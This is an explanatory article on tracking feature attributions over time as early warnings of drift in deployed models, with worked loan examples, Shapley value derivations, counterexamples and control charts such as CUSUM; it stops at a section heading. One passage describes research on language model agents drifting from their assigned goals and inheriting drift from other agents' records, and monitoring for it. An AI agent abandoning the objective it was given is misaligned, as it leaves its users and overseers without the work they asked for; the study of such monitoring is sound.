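# Feature attributions tracked over time as early warnings of change in deployed AI models

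## What an attribution time series is and what it might warn of

Feature attribution methods divide one output of a machine-learning model among its inputs, or *features*, giving each a score for how much it contributed. A bank that rates loan applications with a model can use attribution to see how much of one applicant's rating came from income and how much from debt. It can also score every application and plot each feature's average score by week, which produces an *attribution time series*. If the line for debt climbs while the line for income stays level, either the model or the applicants have changed, and the bank may notice months before it knows which loans defaulted.

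Amazon sells this kind of monitoring as part of its SageMaker cloud service. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, write that a feature's gain or loss of influence "can be an early indication of degradation in the model quality". How early the indication comes, and how often, are empirical questions whose answers depend a good deal on the kind of model and what has changed around it.

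### Attribution in a loan model with two features

Take a linear model that predicts how many loans in a hundred like this one will default, from the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros:

$$f(x) = 20 - 0.2\,x_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{debt}}$$

An applicant who earns 40 and owes 30 gets a prediction of 20 − 8 + 15 = 27. How much of that comes from the debt? One could answer 15, the size of the debt term, but this compares the applicant with somebody who owes nothing, and the bank may have few such customers. Suppose that past applicants earn 50 and owe 20 on average. Comparing with them gives feature *j* an attribution equal to its coefficient times its distance from the mean:

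$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for linear models with independent features. Income contributes −0.2 × (40 − 50) = +2 and debt contributes 0.5 × (30 − 20) = +5. The average prediction is 20 − 10 + 10 = 20, and the two attributions add up to the difference between that average and the applicant's prediction of 27. This holds for every applicant, because subtracting the average prediction from the applicant's prediction cancels the intercept and leaves the sum of the attributions.

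The past applicants serve as *background data*, the inputs or fixed values that stand in for a feature when the calculation treats it as absent. The choice of background can change the scores. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model in which gender is one of the features. With zeros as the background, a man's gender scores 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model and the man are the same. With the average as the background, both codings give the same score.

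Most deployed models have no single coefficient per feature, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The usual way round this is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up: each employee's credit is the profit added by their arrival, averaged over the groups they might join. For a model, the features arrive one at a time, each switching from its background value to the applicant's own, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in prediction at its arrival, averaged over all orders of arrival. As a formula:

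$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

*D* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset without *j*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when the features in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest take theirs from the background. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

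If the loan model also adds four points for anyone who earns under 45 and owes more than 25, the applicant above scores 31. We start from an average applicant, who scores 20, and substitute this applicant's values one at a time. If we change income first, the prediction rises to 22, and changing debt then raises it to 31, so income adds 2 and debt adds 9. If we change debt first, debt adds 5 and income adds 6. Averaging the two orders splits the four joint points evenly, giving income 4 and debt 7, which again sum to the gap between the prediction and the starting point.

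Two features give only two orders to average over, but the work grows exponentially with the number of features. SHAP, the common family of methods for computing Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations or shortcuts for particular types of model, and errors in these can move a series on their own.

### From scores to a series

Suppose that four people apply in week 1, with incomes of 40, 60, 45 and 55 and debts of 30, 10, 22 and 18. Under the original linear model, the attributions for debt are +5, −5, +1 and −1. Their plain average is zero, which would suggest that debt hardly matters. The average of their absolute values is 3.0, and for income it is 1.5. This mean absolute score is a common summary of a feature's importance; Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compute it on data before and after a change. Carried on for six weeks, the series might run like this:

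| Week | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

The bank can use weeks 1 to 3 as the *reference window*, the early period it treats as normal and compares later weeks against. From week 4, the attribution for debt starts to change.

The background should stay fixed because recalculating it can hide a change in the data. Suppose each of the four applicants owed 10 more, so that their debts were 40, 20, 32 and 28. With the average debt fixed at 20, the score for debt would rise from 3.0 to 5.0. If the bank recalculated the average every week, it would compare the same debts with 30, and the score would stay at 3.0.

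Averages also lose the shape of the distribution. Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of attributions, and call a difference between those on reference data and those on new data an *explanation shift*. Their detector is a second model trained to distinguish the two sets of attributions. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the monitored model is treating the new data as it treated the reference data.

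### Kinds of drift

*Covariate drift* is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Hospitals record the training coughs in silent rooms, with clear beginnings and ends. People who use the model through a phone app record over background noise and may start halfway through a cough, so the model receives different recordings even though the disease still produces the same cough.

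*Label drift* is a change in how common each correct answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1 percent of them from patients with pneumonia. By January the model flags 5 percent of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on X-rays, but it has become much more common. The true rate may be even higher than 5 percent, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

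*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives another X-ray example, in which a patchy haze on the lungs that meant bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might mean COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards, even though the image is identical.

These categories overlap in practice. Lipton and colleagues note that a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence in an epidemic, so label drift can also change the relation between inputs and answers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, keep concept drift separate by requiring that the inputs stay the same, but they seldom do. A recession, for example, can raise applicants' debts and make default more likely at any given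 level of debt.

The distinction still matters for attribution because the Shapley formula uses only the model, the inputs and the background, not the correct answers. If only the correct answers change, the attribution series will stay flat while the model's predictions become wrong.

### Three situations behind one phrase

When people say that a deployed model's reasoning has changed, they may be describing any of three situations, and a shift in the attribution series means something different in each.

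A *frozen model* is a deployed model whose weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change during the monitored period. If the background is also fixed, only changes in the inputs can move the series. In the table, the debt series rose from 3.0 to 5.7 because the average distance of applicants' debts from 20 grew from 6 to 11.4, while the bank's formula stayed the same from week 1 to week 6. Calling this a change of reasoning is a stretch for a linear model, but the phrase fits better for a model with interactions, such as the version with the four-point rule. If more applicants have both low incomes and high debts, the same model begins to settle many cases by a rule that seldom applied before, perhaps in a region where the training data were thin.

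A change in the model's weights can produce the same rise. Suppose the bank retrains the model and the coefficient on debt goes from 0.5 to 0.95. The week 1 applicants would then give 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, the same figure the old version gave in week 6. Someone who sees only the series can't tell whether the applicants or the model changed. They could find out by keeping the week 1 applicants on file and running them through the current model, since an unchanged model would give 3.0 and the retrained one 5.7. The bank knows when it retrained, so it would use the series mostly to learn what the retraining did.

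Customers who use a language model on another company's servers often don't know when it changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that only two of nine providers published a central list of which dated version each general model name currently stood for. From May 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of the underlying model. Providers can also change a service without changing the model's weights, by altering the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the documents the system retrieves, or the routing of requests between models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted language model services for more than four months, recorded the probabilities of the first word fragment of the reply, and found 37 suspected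 changes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. An outsider's attribution series for a hosted model would have much the same ambiguity, so a jump in it would be evidence that something in the service changed, but only weak evidence of what changed.

The remaining situation concerns a language model *agent*, which works through a long task by using tools and reading the results. Its weights are fixed, but its context, the text it reads at each step, keeps growing. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies *goal drift* under these conditions, meaning an agent's movement away from the objective it was given, as seen in what it does or fails to do. Formally this is a frozen model with new inputs, but the agent writes many of those inputs itself, so an early lapse becomes part of what it reads later. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports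 that agents that resist pressure on their own often inherit drift when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

Here the features are pieces of text, and the hope is that the share of attribution going to the original instruction will fall before the agent's behavior gets worse. But the share can also fall simply because the context grows. An instruction of 500 tokens (word fragments) makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. If attribution were spread evenly over the text, the instruction's share would drop a hundredfold with no change in what the agent was trying to do. We should therefore expect the share to fall during any long task, and monitoring would require a baseline for how fast it falls in agents that stay on task.

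### What a warning has to do

Tracking attributions is worth the trouble because deployers can't see a model's mistakes as they happen. A lender learns whether a loan was sound only when it falls due and, as Mougan Navarro points out, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the outcomes it does see are a biased sample. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues describe correct answers as often delayed, costly or unavailable, and warn that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice a decline in the model's performance. Computing attributions doesn't require correct answers, so a bank or a hospital can do it the same day the model makes its predictions.

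That makes attributions available, but not necessarily informative. To serve as an early warning, the series must shift when a harmful change occurs, remain stable otherwise, and shift before the harm is done.

Attributions may not change when a model becomes more harmful. Zafar and colleagues added noise to the inputs of models for tasks such as credit scoring and found cases where SHAP scores stayed stable while false positives rose sharply for protected groups.

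Staying quiet is just as hard, because plenty of change does no damage. Dolin and colleagues put the point as two separate statistical tests. One asks whether the data have the same distribution as before. The other asks whether performance *M* has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

$$M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$$

An alarm on attributions detects a change in the attributions, but its users want to know whether the model's predictions have got worse. In the loan example, if 0.5 is the right coefficient for large debts as well as small ones, the predictions in week 6 are as good as those in week 1. The alarm is then false, even though the series has correctly recorded that debts now lie further from the old average. Tracking many features produces more false alarms. A bank that tracks fifty features weekly makes 2,600 comparisons a year, so even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand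 would produce two or three a year. Control charts such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they cross a limit, are designed to manage the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection.

*Lead time* is the time from an alarm to the onset of harm, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the onset. Suppose the bank sets its limit at 3.6, so the alarm sounds in week 4. The lead time is three weeks if predictions start to go badly wrong in week 7, and minus two weeks if they started to in week 2. Even in the second case, the alarm might be useful to the bank, since the defaults will not show up for a year. But claims about early warning easily confuse this quick detection of harm already under way with warning before harm begins.

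*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) measures lead time in this way for frozen models that classify networks. It guards against the confusion with two control conditions: a sudden collapse, which should leave no room for a lead, and a harmless change, which should set off no alarm. The paper dates harm from when the model's sets of answers stop containing the right one at the promised rate, say 90 percent. This tends to happen before accuracy falls, because a model's confidence erodes before its top answer changes, so an alarm will usually show a shorter lead on this measure than it would against accuracy.

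## What can be proved about attribution changes

For a frozen model with fixed background data, the attributions depend only on the inputs. The prediction in turn depends only on the attributions, because it equals their sum plus a constant φ₀, the average prediction on the background data:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \phi(x) \;\longrightarrow\; f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

A good deal follows from this chain without any experiment, as long as the software computes the attributions exactly.

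### Inputs, attributions and predictions

Mougan and colleagues prove that if two applicants get different predictions, at least one feature must have a different attribution score, because the two sets of attributions have different sums. The same reasoning applies to whole populations. If the distribution of predictions changes from one month to the next, the distribution of attributions must have changed too, because attributions with the same distribution would have given the same distribution of sums, and so of predictions. A change in the distribution of attributions in turn implies a change in the distribution of inputs, because inputs with the same distribution would have produced the same distribution of attributions.

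The chain also limits how large each change can be. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. "The debt score exceeds 6" is an event about attributions, but it is also an event about inputs, since it holds for a definite set of applicants. Any gap between two months' attributions is therefore a gap between their inputs as well:

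$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{predictions}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\text{attributions}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\text{inputs})$$

Attributions contain no information that the inputs lack, so the best possible test on the raw inputs would do at least as well as any test on the attributions. But nobody knows the best test in advance, and raw inputs vary in many ways that don't affect the model's predictions. Attributions can help in practice because they leave out this irrelevant variation and weight the rest by its effect on the prediction.

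How much information the filter removes depends on the model. In the linear loan model it removes none, so the debt series contains the same information as the debt data. For example, a debt score of 5 means the applicant owes 20 + 5/0.5 = 30.

These results are about the attributions of all features taken together, applicant by applicant. A chart of each feature's average score keeps much less. Suppose the four applicants of week 1 come back with the same four incomes and the same four debts, but differently paired, so that the person who earns 40 now owes 10 and the person who earns 60 owes 30:

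| | Scores for income and debt | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | (+2, +5), (−2, −5), (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | 27, 13, 22, 18 |
| Re-paired | (+2, −5), (−2, +5), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) | 17, 23, 20, 20 |

The predictions are now much closer together, but the mean absolute scores are still 1.5 for income and 3.0 for debt. A bank would notice the change if it charted the predictions, but not if it charted only the two attribution series.

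### Changes that do not reach the predictions

The converse of each implication is false, and Mougan and colleagues give a toy counterexample for each. In one, a model learns to predict the product of two features, and a third feature doesn't affect the answer. They drew 50,000 cases and then added 1 to the third feature in all of them. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, easily detected the change in the input but found no change in the attributions or the predictions. Attributions are meant to filter out such changes, because a bank has no reason to worry about a feature that its model ignores, as long as the feature doesn't affect the correct answer either.

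In the other example, the model adds two features. In the training data, the first is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. Then they swap ranges. The sum keeps the same distribution, a triangle from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2 (the paper calls it uniform, an error that doesn't affect the argument). With the background fixed at the old averages of 0.5 and 1.5, the first feature's attributions shift up by 1, from a range of −0.5 to 0.5 to a range of 0.5 to 1.5, and the second's shift down by 1. Each feature's mean absolute attribution rises from 0.25 to 1.0, while the distribution of predictions stays the same.

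Mougan and colleagues present this as a success for attributions, since the attributions register a change that the predictions miss. But in Mougan Navarro's version, the correct answer is still the sum of the two features, so the model is as accurate after the swap as before. In *Monitoring feature attributions*, a guide to Google's monitoring service, Taly and Sato (2021) count shifts that cancel out in this way as false positives, which is the right label when the goal is early warning of failure.

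### A change in correlation alone

Mougan and colleagues tested a change that affected only the relation between two features. They drew 50,000 cases in which two normally distributed features were independent, and 50,000 in which their correlation was 0.2. Each feature on its own had the same distribution in both sets. The monitored model, built from boosted decision trees, was trained to predict the product of the two features. Tests on each input separately found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on each feature's attributions did (p = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸).

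A little algebra explains the gap. Suppose the model has learned the product exactly. Both features average zero, so knowing only one of them leaves the expected prediction at zero, and the two features split the product evenly:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1 x_2$$

For features with a standard deviation of 1, the average product equals the correlation. The average attribution therefore rises from 0 to 0.1, even though neither input's own distribution has changed.

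The p-values are tiny in large part because the sample is large. These attributions have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a shift of 0.1 is modest, and with 100 cases in each window the two averages would differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The mean absolute score is even less sensitive to the change because it ignores the sign of the product, and it rises only from 0.318 to 0.325. Taly and Sato report that Google's service compares average absolute attributions, so it could easily miss a change that is obvious in the full distribution.

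A test on the predictions would have worked just as well, because each attribution here is half the prediction. Mougan and colleagues report in their own comparison of methods that tests on predictions, and tests on all the inputs jointly, catch this kind of change. Attributions also show which features are involved, which helps with diagnosis. But the swap is the only one of these toy examples in which attributions detect something that predictions miss, and the model was still performing well in that case.

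### Failure through a feature the model ignores

The filter judges relevance by what the model uses, which may differ from what determines the correct answer. Taly and Sato show how badly this can go wrong with a task called XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In their training data the second input is always 0, so the answer always equals the first input, and the model simply outputs $x_1$. The table adds the attributions, measured from the average training case:

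| Data | Inputs ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Correct answers | Model's answers | Accuracy | Scores for $x_1$ | Scores for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100% | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Second input moves | (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0% | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| First input moves | (1, 0) only | 1 | 1 | 100% | +0.5 | 0 |

When the second input, $x_2$, moves to 1, the model goes from always right to always wrong, but the attributions do not change. A better attribution method would not help, because the model does ignore $x_2$. A chart of the inputs would have shown the shift immediately, so Taly and Sato recommend monitoring feature distributions alongside attributions.

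The last row is their false positive. The first input is now always 1, so the distribution of its attributions has changed, but the model still gets everything right. Whether an alarm would sound depends on how the attributions are summarized, because the average score rises from 0 to 0.5 while the mean absolute score stays at 0.5.

### Two claims about linear models

Mougan and colleagues also say that attributions reveal a change in correlation even when the model is linear and so doesn't multiply features together. Taly and Sato disagree, arguing that each feature's attributions in a linear model drift only in proportion to the feature itself, so a change in correlation alone goes undetected. The experiment with the product doesn't settle this, since that model was not linear. The two claims are about different calculations.

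Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two ways of treating a feature as absent. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the absent feature from the background data, ignoring its correlation with the other features. For a linear model, this gives the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. *Observational* Shapley values fill in what one would expect given the features that are present. For example, if high earners tend to owe more, the calculation fills in a lower debt when income is low. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two agree only when the features are independent, and that the gap can be large.

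For a linear model with two normally distributed features, the observational score of the first works out as

$$\phi_1 = a\,d_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(b\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,d_1 - a\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\,d_2\right)$$

where *a* and *b* are the coefficients, *d* is a feature's distance from its mean, σ its standard deviation and ρ the correlation. If ρ is zero, only the interventional score $a\,d_1$ remains.

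The scores now depend on which data supply the correlation ρ in the formula. Mougan and colleagues' derivation takes ρ from the new data, which amounts to refitting the explainer. Suppose that incomes and debts, in thousands of euros, have equal spread, and that their correlation among loan applicants rises from 0 to 0.4. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 30 used to score +2 for income and +5 for debt. After refitting, the scores are +1.4 and +5.6, although neither the applicant nor the bank's formula has changed. If the bank instead keeps the explainer it fitted to the earlier applicants, ρ stays at 0 and the scores stay at +2 and +5. Since neither feature's own distribution has changed, neither series moves, and Taly and Sato's claim holds.

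Refitting does not change the interventional scores here, because they use only the means. A frozen observational explainer can respond to the change if the features were already correlated in the reference data, because each feature's score then depends partly on the other feature's value.

Refitting can also hide a change, as with the bank that recalculated its average debt every week. In the swap example, it would put both sets of attributions back between −0.5 and 0.5. It also invalidates the proof that changed predictions imply changed attributions, because that proof requires φ₀ to stay constant.

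Observational scores also weaken the filter. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero, but the observational method gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model uses. A monitor built on observational scores could therefore raise an alarm over a feature with no effect on the output. Interventional scores with a fixed background seem the better default for monitoring a frozen model's behavior, and correlations need to be charted separately.

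### Why concept drift needs labels

In the XOR case, a chart of the second input, $x_2$, would have revealed the failure. If the company had never recorded $x_2$, it would have seen the same even mix of zeros and ones in $x_1$ as before, even though the correct answer for each value had flipped. Without $x_2$ in the data, the covariate drift becomes concept drift, and no chart of the recorded inputs, attributions or predictions can show it.

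Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives the general argument that any statistic computed from the inputs keeps its distribution as long as the inputs keep theirs, whatever happens to the labels. Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million LendingClub loans made between 2008 and 2018. A model trained on the 2008 loans scored the later ones, and Solozobov flipped the recorded outcome of a growing share of them, from 3 percent in 2009 to 25 percent from 2013 onwards. In all ten years, four monitors of features, scores and confidence gave exactly the same readings with and without the flips. The argument guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitors. However, ordinary changes in borrowers and lending had pushed all four monitors past their alarm limits by 2012, with or without the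 flipped outcomes.

Attributions of a frozen model are a statistic of this kind, so the same argument applies to them. In 2022, an early version of the work on explanation shift by Mougan and colleagues gave an apparent counterexample, in which two features swap roles in determining the answer. The distributions of inputs, answers and predictions stay the same while the attributions change, but the changed attributions come from a second model trained on the new answers. The original model's attributions would not have changed, and Mougan Navarro later presented the same example as a negative result. Comparing the two models can still show what changed in the world, but a bank with enough new outcomes to train a second model could also use them to measure the first model's accuracy directly.

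### Estimating accuracy without labels

Concept drift cannot be detected from the inputs alone if their distribution stays the same. Even when the inputs change, the change may not determine the model's new accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and answers, and of the new distribution of inputs, is not always enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy. The accuracy can be worked out only if those facts, together with some assumption about the drift, determine the new relation between inputs and answers.

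In a made-up example, a clinic's model diagnoses an infection in anyone who coughs. Of 1,000 patients last month, 500 were infected, and 450 of those coughed. Of the 500 healthy patients, 150 coughed. The model was right about 450 infected and 350 healthy patients, an accuracy of 80 percent. This month 780 of 1,000 patients cough, up from 600.

If this is covariate drift, the infection rates among people who cough and people who don't are the same as last month, so 75 percent of those who cough are infected and 87.5 percent of those who don't are healthy. Accuracy has fallen to about 78 percent. If it is label drift, infected and healthy people each cough at the same rate as before, and the extra coughs mean that 800 patients are now infected. The model correctly classifies 720 infected and 140 healthy patients, so accuracy has risen to 86 percent. The inputs are identical in the two cases,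 so the attributions are too, and an alarm on the cough series would respond the same way to both.

Estimates of accuracy without labels therefore depend on an assumption about what has stayed the same. Garg and colleagues describe the cases of covariate drift and label drift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) adds *sparse joint shift*, in which only the answers and a few features change directly, and other features change only as a result. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) describes two other approaches, one using the model's confidence and the other using distortions that leave the answer unchanged.

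| Assumption | What stays the same | How to estimate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | How likely each answer is, given the inputs | Give old labeled cases more weight if their inputs have become more common |
| Label drift | The distribution of inputs that goes with each answer | Give old labeled cases more weight if their answers have become more common |
| Sparse joint shift | The distribution of the other features, given the answer and the few that change | Reweight old cases to match statistics of the new inputs |
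| Calibration | The match between the model's confidence and how often it is right | Average the model's confidence on the new cases |
| Label-preserving distortion | The answer to each case, while its inputs change | Match each new case to an old one and reuse its answer |

Each assumption can fail without any sign in the unlabeled data. Covariate drift also requires the new inputs to lie within the range of the old ones. The XOR example violates this because the training data contain no cases with a second input of 1 to reweight. Calibration tends to break under drift, which is when the estimate matters most. Label-preserving distortion suits faults such as specks on a camera lens, and Decker and colleagues can bound the error under this assumption. If the distortion changes the probabilities of the answers by at most ε, and the loss for a single case never exceeds 1, the estimated loss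 is within 2ε of the true loss.

Methods of this kind can still do well on commonly tested drifts. Garg and colleagues' method picks a confidence threshold on old data so that the share of cases above it equals the known accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. These estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks, though their theorem implies that the method must fail on some other drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research assumes a single known source of change, whereas population changes and data faults can occur together.

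Attribution monitoring also relies on the assumption, which its users seldom state, that harmful changes will come through features the model uses and that changes in those features will usually be harmful. Decker and colleagues point out that it remains unclear when this assumption holds well enough for an alarm to reliably indicate worse performance.

More unlabeled data cannot settle the matter. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for models that return a set of plausible answers and must include the right one at a promised rate for every class. Two different relations between inputs and answers can fit the same unlabeled data but require different sets. Without new labels, a method that keeps the promised rate under both must return needlessly large sets under one of them. New labels remove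 the ambiguity, but halving the permitted error in the thresholds that define the sets takes about four times as many labels. A coarse question can need relatively few. If the clinic tested 400 of this month's patients at random, it could estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, enough to tell 78 percent from 86.

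## Control charts applied to attributions

A bank can tell whether its model's attributions have moved more than they usually do, although without labels it can't tell from them whether the model has become less accurate. Factories have long faced the same problem. A bottling machine never fills two bottles exactly alike, so its operators must decide when a few low readings justify stopping the line. They use a *control chart*, which plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a set limit. To use one for attributions, the bank has to turn each week's scores into a single number and then choose the limits.

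### One number per window

The table below summarizes the debt scores of four loan applicants in three ways, using the linear model from earlier. The summaries are the mean absolute score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance from week 1, and the ranking score that Amazon's monitoring service uses. Incomes are the same in every row, so the mean absolute score for income is always 1.5.

| Debts | Debt scores | Mean absolute score | KS distance | Ranking score |
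|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 22, 18 (week 1) | +5, −5, +1, −1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30, 30, 22, 22 | +5, +5, +1, +1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40, 0, 24, 16 | +10, −10, +2, −2 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 22, 18, 21, 19 | +1, −1, +0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

In the second row every applicant owes more than the old average, so the average prediction has risen by 3, but the mean absolute score hasn't changed. In the third row the mean absolute score doubles, while the KS distance is only half as large as in the second. Distances are almost never zero, even when nothing has changed, because two random samples almost always differ a little. With four applicants, the smallest possible nonzero distance is 0.25. To set a limit, the bank would have to learn from its reference weeks how large a distance is normal.

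The ranking score is *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), a measure that search engineers use to grade the order of results. Nigenda and colleagues chose it because they wanted an alarm that responds to changes in the order of features, and responds more strongly when the feature that drops had a high score in training. List the features by their attribution in the training data as $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and by their attribution in live data as $f'_1, f'_2, \dots$, and let $a(f)$ be a feature's training score. Then

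$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Each position has a weight: 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives a hypothetical model for college admissions:

| Feature | Training score | Live score |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
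| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In training order, the weighted sum is 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.04. The live order is the reverse, so the sum is 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.72. The ratio is 0.69, well below the 0.90 at which Amazon's service raises an alert.

The live scores affect this result only through their order. If every live score were half the training score (0.35, 0.25 and 0.025), the order would be unchanged and NDCG would be 1. NDCG is also 1 in all six weeks of the loan series from the start, in which the score for debt climbs from 3.0 to 5.7 while income stays near 1.5. Some changes of order don't trigger the alarm either. NDCG is 0.93 if the SAT score and the grade average swap places, and 0.94 if class rank jumps from last place to second. The alarm therefore catches large reversals but misses gradual change, which is the kind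 most likely to give early warning.

The fixed threshold of 0.90 also doesn't depend on the number of features or on how much the ranking varies in an ordinary week, so a customer can't know how often to expect a false alarm. The experiments by Nigenda and colleagues don't show this either, because they test retraining schedules, computing overhead and alarms on a measure of bias.

AWS closed the whole monitoring service to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but it will get no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools instead and says they can take over attribution monitoring, but the drift reports it describes compare the distribution of each input. By default, one of the tools sends an alert when more than 30 percent of the features have drifted, and another when more than 5 percent have.

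### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a feature's weekly mean absolute score averages 0.20 over the reference weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.02 that includes any noise from the attribution method. The oldest kind of control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, sets limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, here at 0.14 and 0.26. It checks each week separately, so it detects a big jump quickly but a small, lasting shift slowly.

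In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, which carries evidence over from one week to the next. It keeps two running totals, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

$$S^+_t = \max(0,\; S^+_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

$$S^-_t = \max(0,\; S^-_{t-1} + \mu - k - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's figure, μ is the reference mean and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart signals an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold *h*. Subtracting *k* every week makes both totals tend to fall back toward zero when there is no shift. The floor at zero keeps them from becoming negative over a long stable period, which would delay detection of a later shift.

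Take *k* = 0.01 and *h* = 0.08, and let the true mean fall to 0.18 from week 4. The downward total grows by 0.19 minus the week's figure:

| Week | Figure | Added | Downward total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.18 | +0.01 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.16 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
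| 9 | 0.17 | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 0.17 | +0.02 | 0.09 |

The alarm sounds in week 11, the eighth week after the fall, although no single figure comes near the Shewhart limit of 0.14. Eight weeks is typical, because the total grows by an average of 0.01 a week and must reach 0.08 to trigger the alarm. The three-sigma Shewhart chart takes 44 weeks on average, because it signals only when a figure is at least two standard deviations below the new mean, and the probability of that is about 2.3 percent each week.

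The chart also helps to date the shift, which probably began in week 4 because the total was last zero in week 3. The estimated new mean is μ minus *k* minus the average weekly rise in the total over the eight weeks since then: 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.09/8 = 0.179.

### Run lengths and rival detectors

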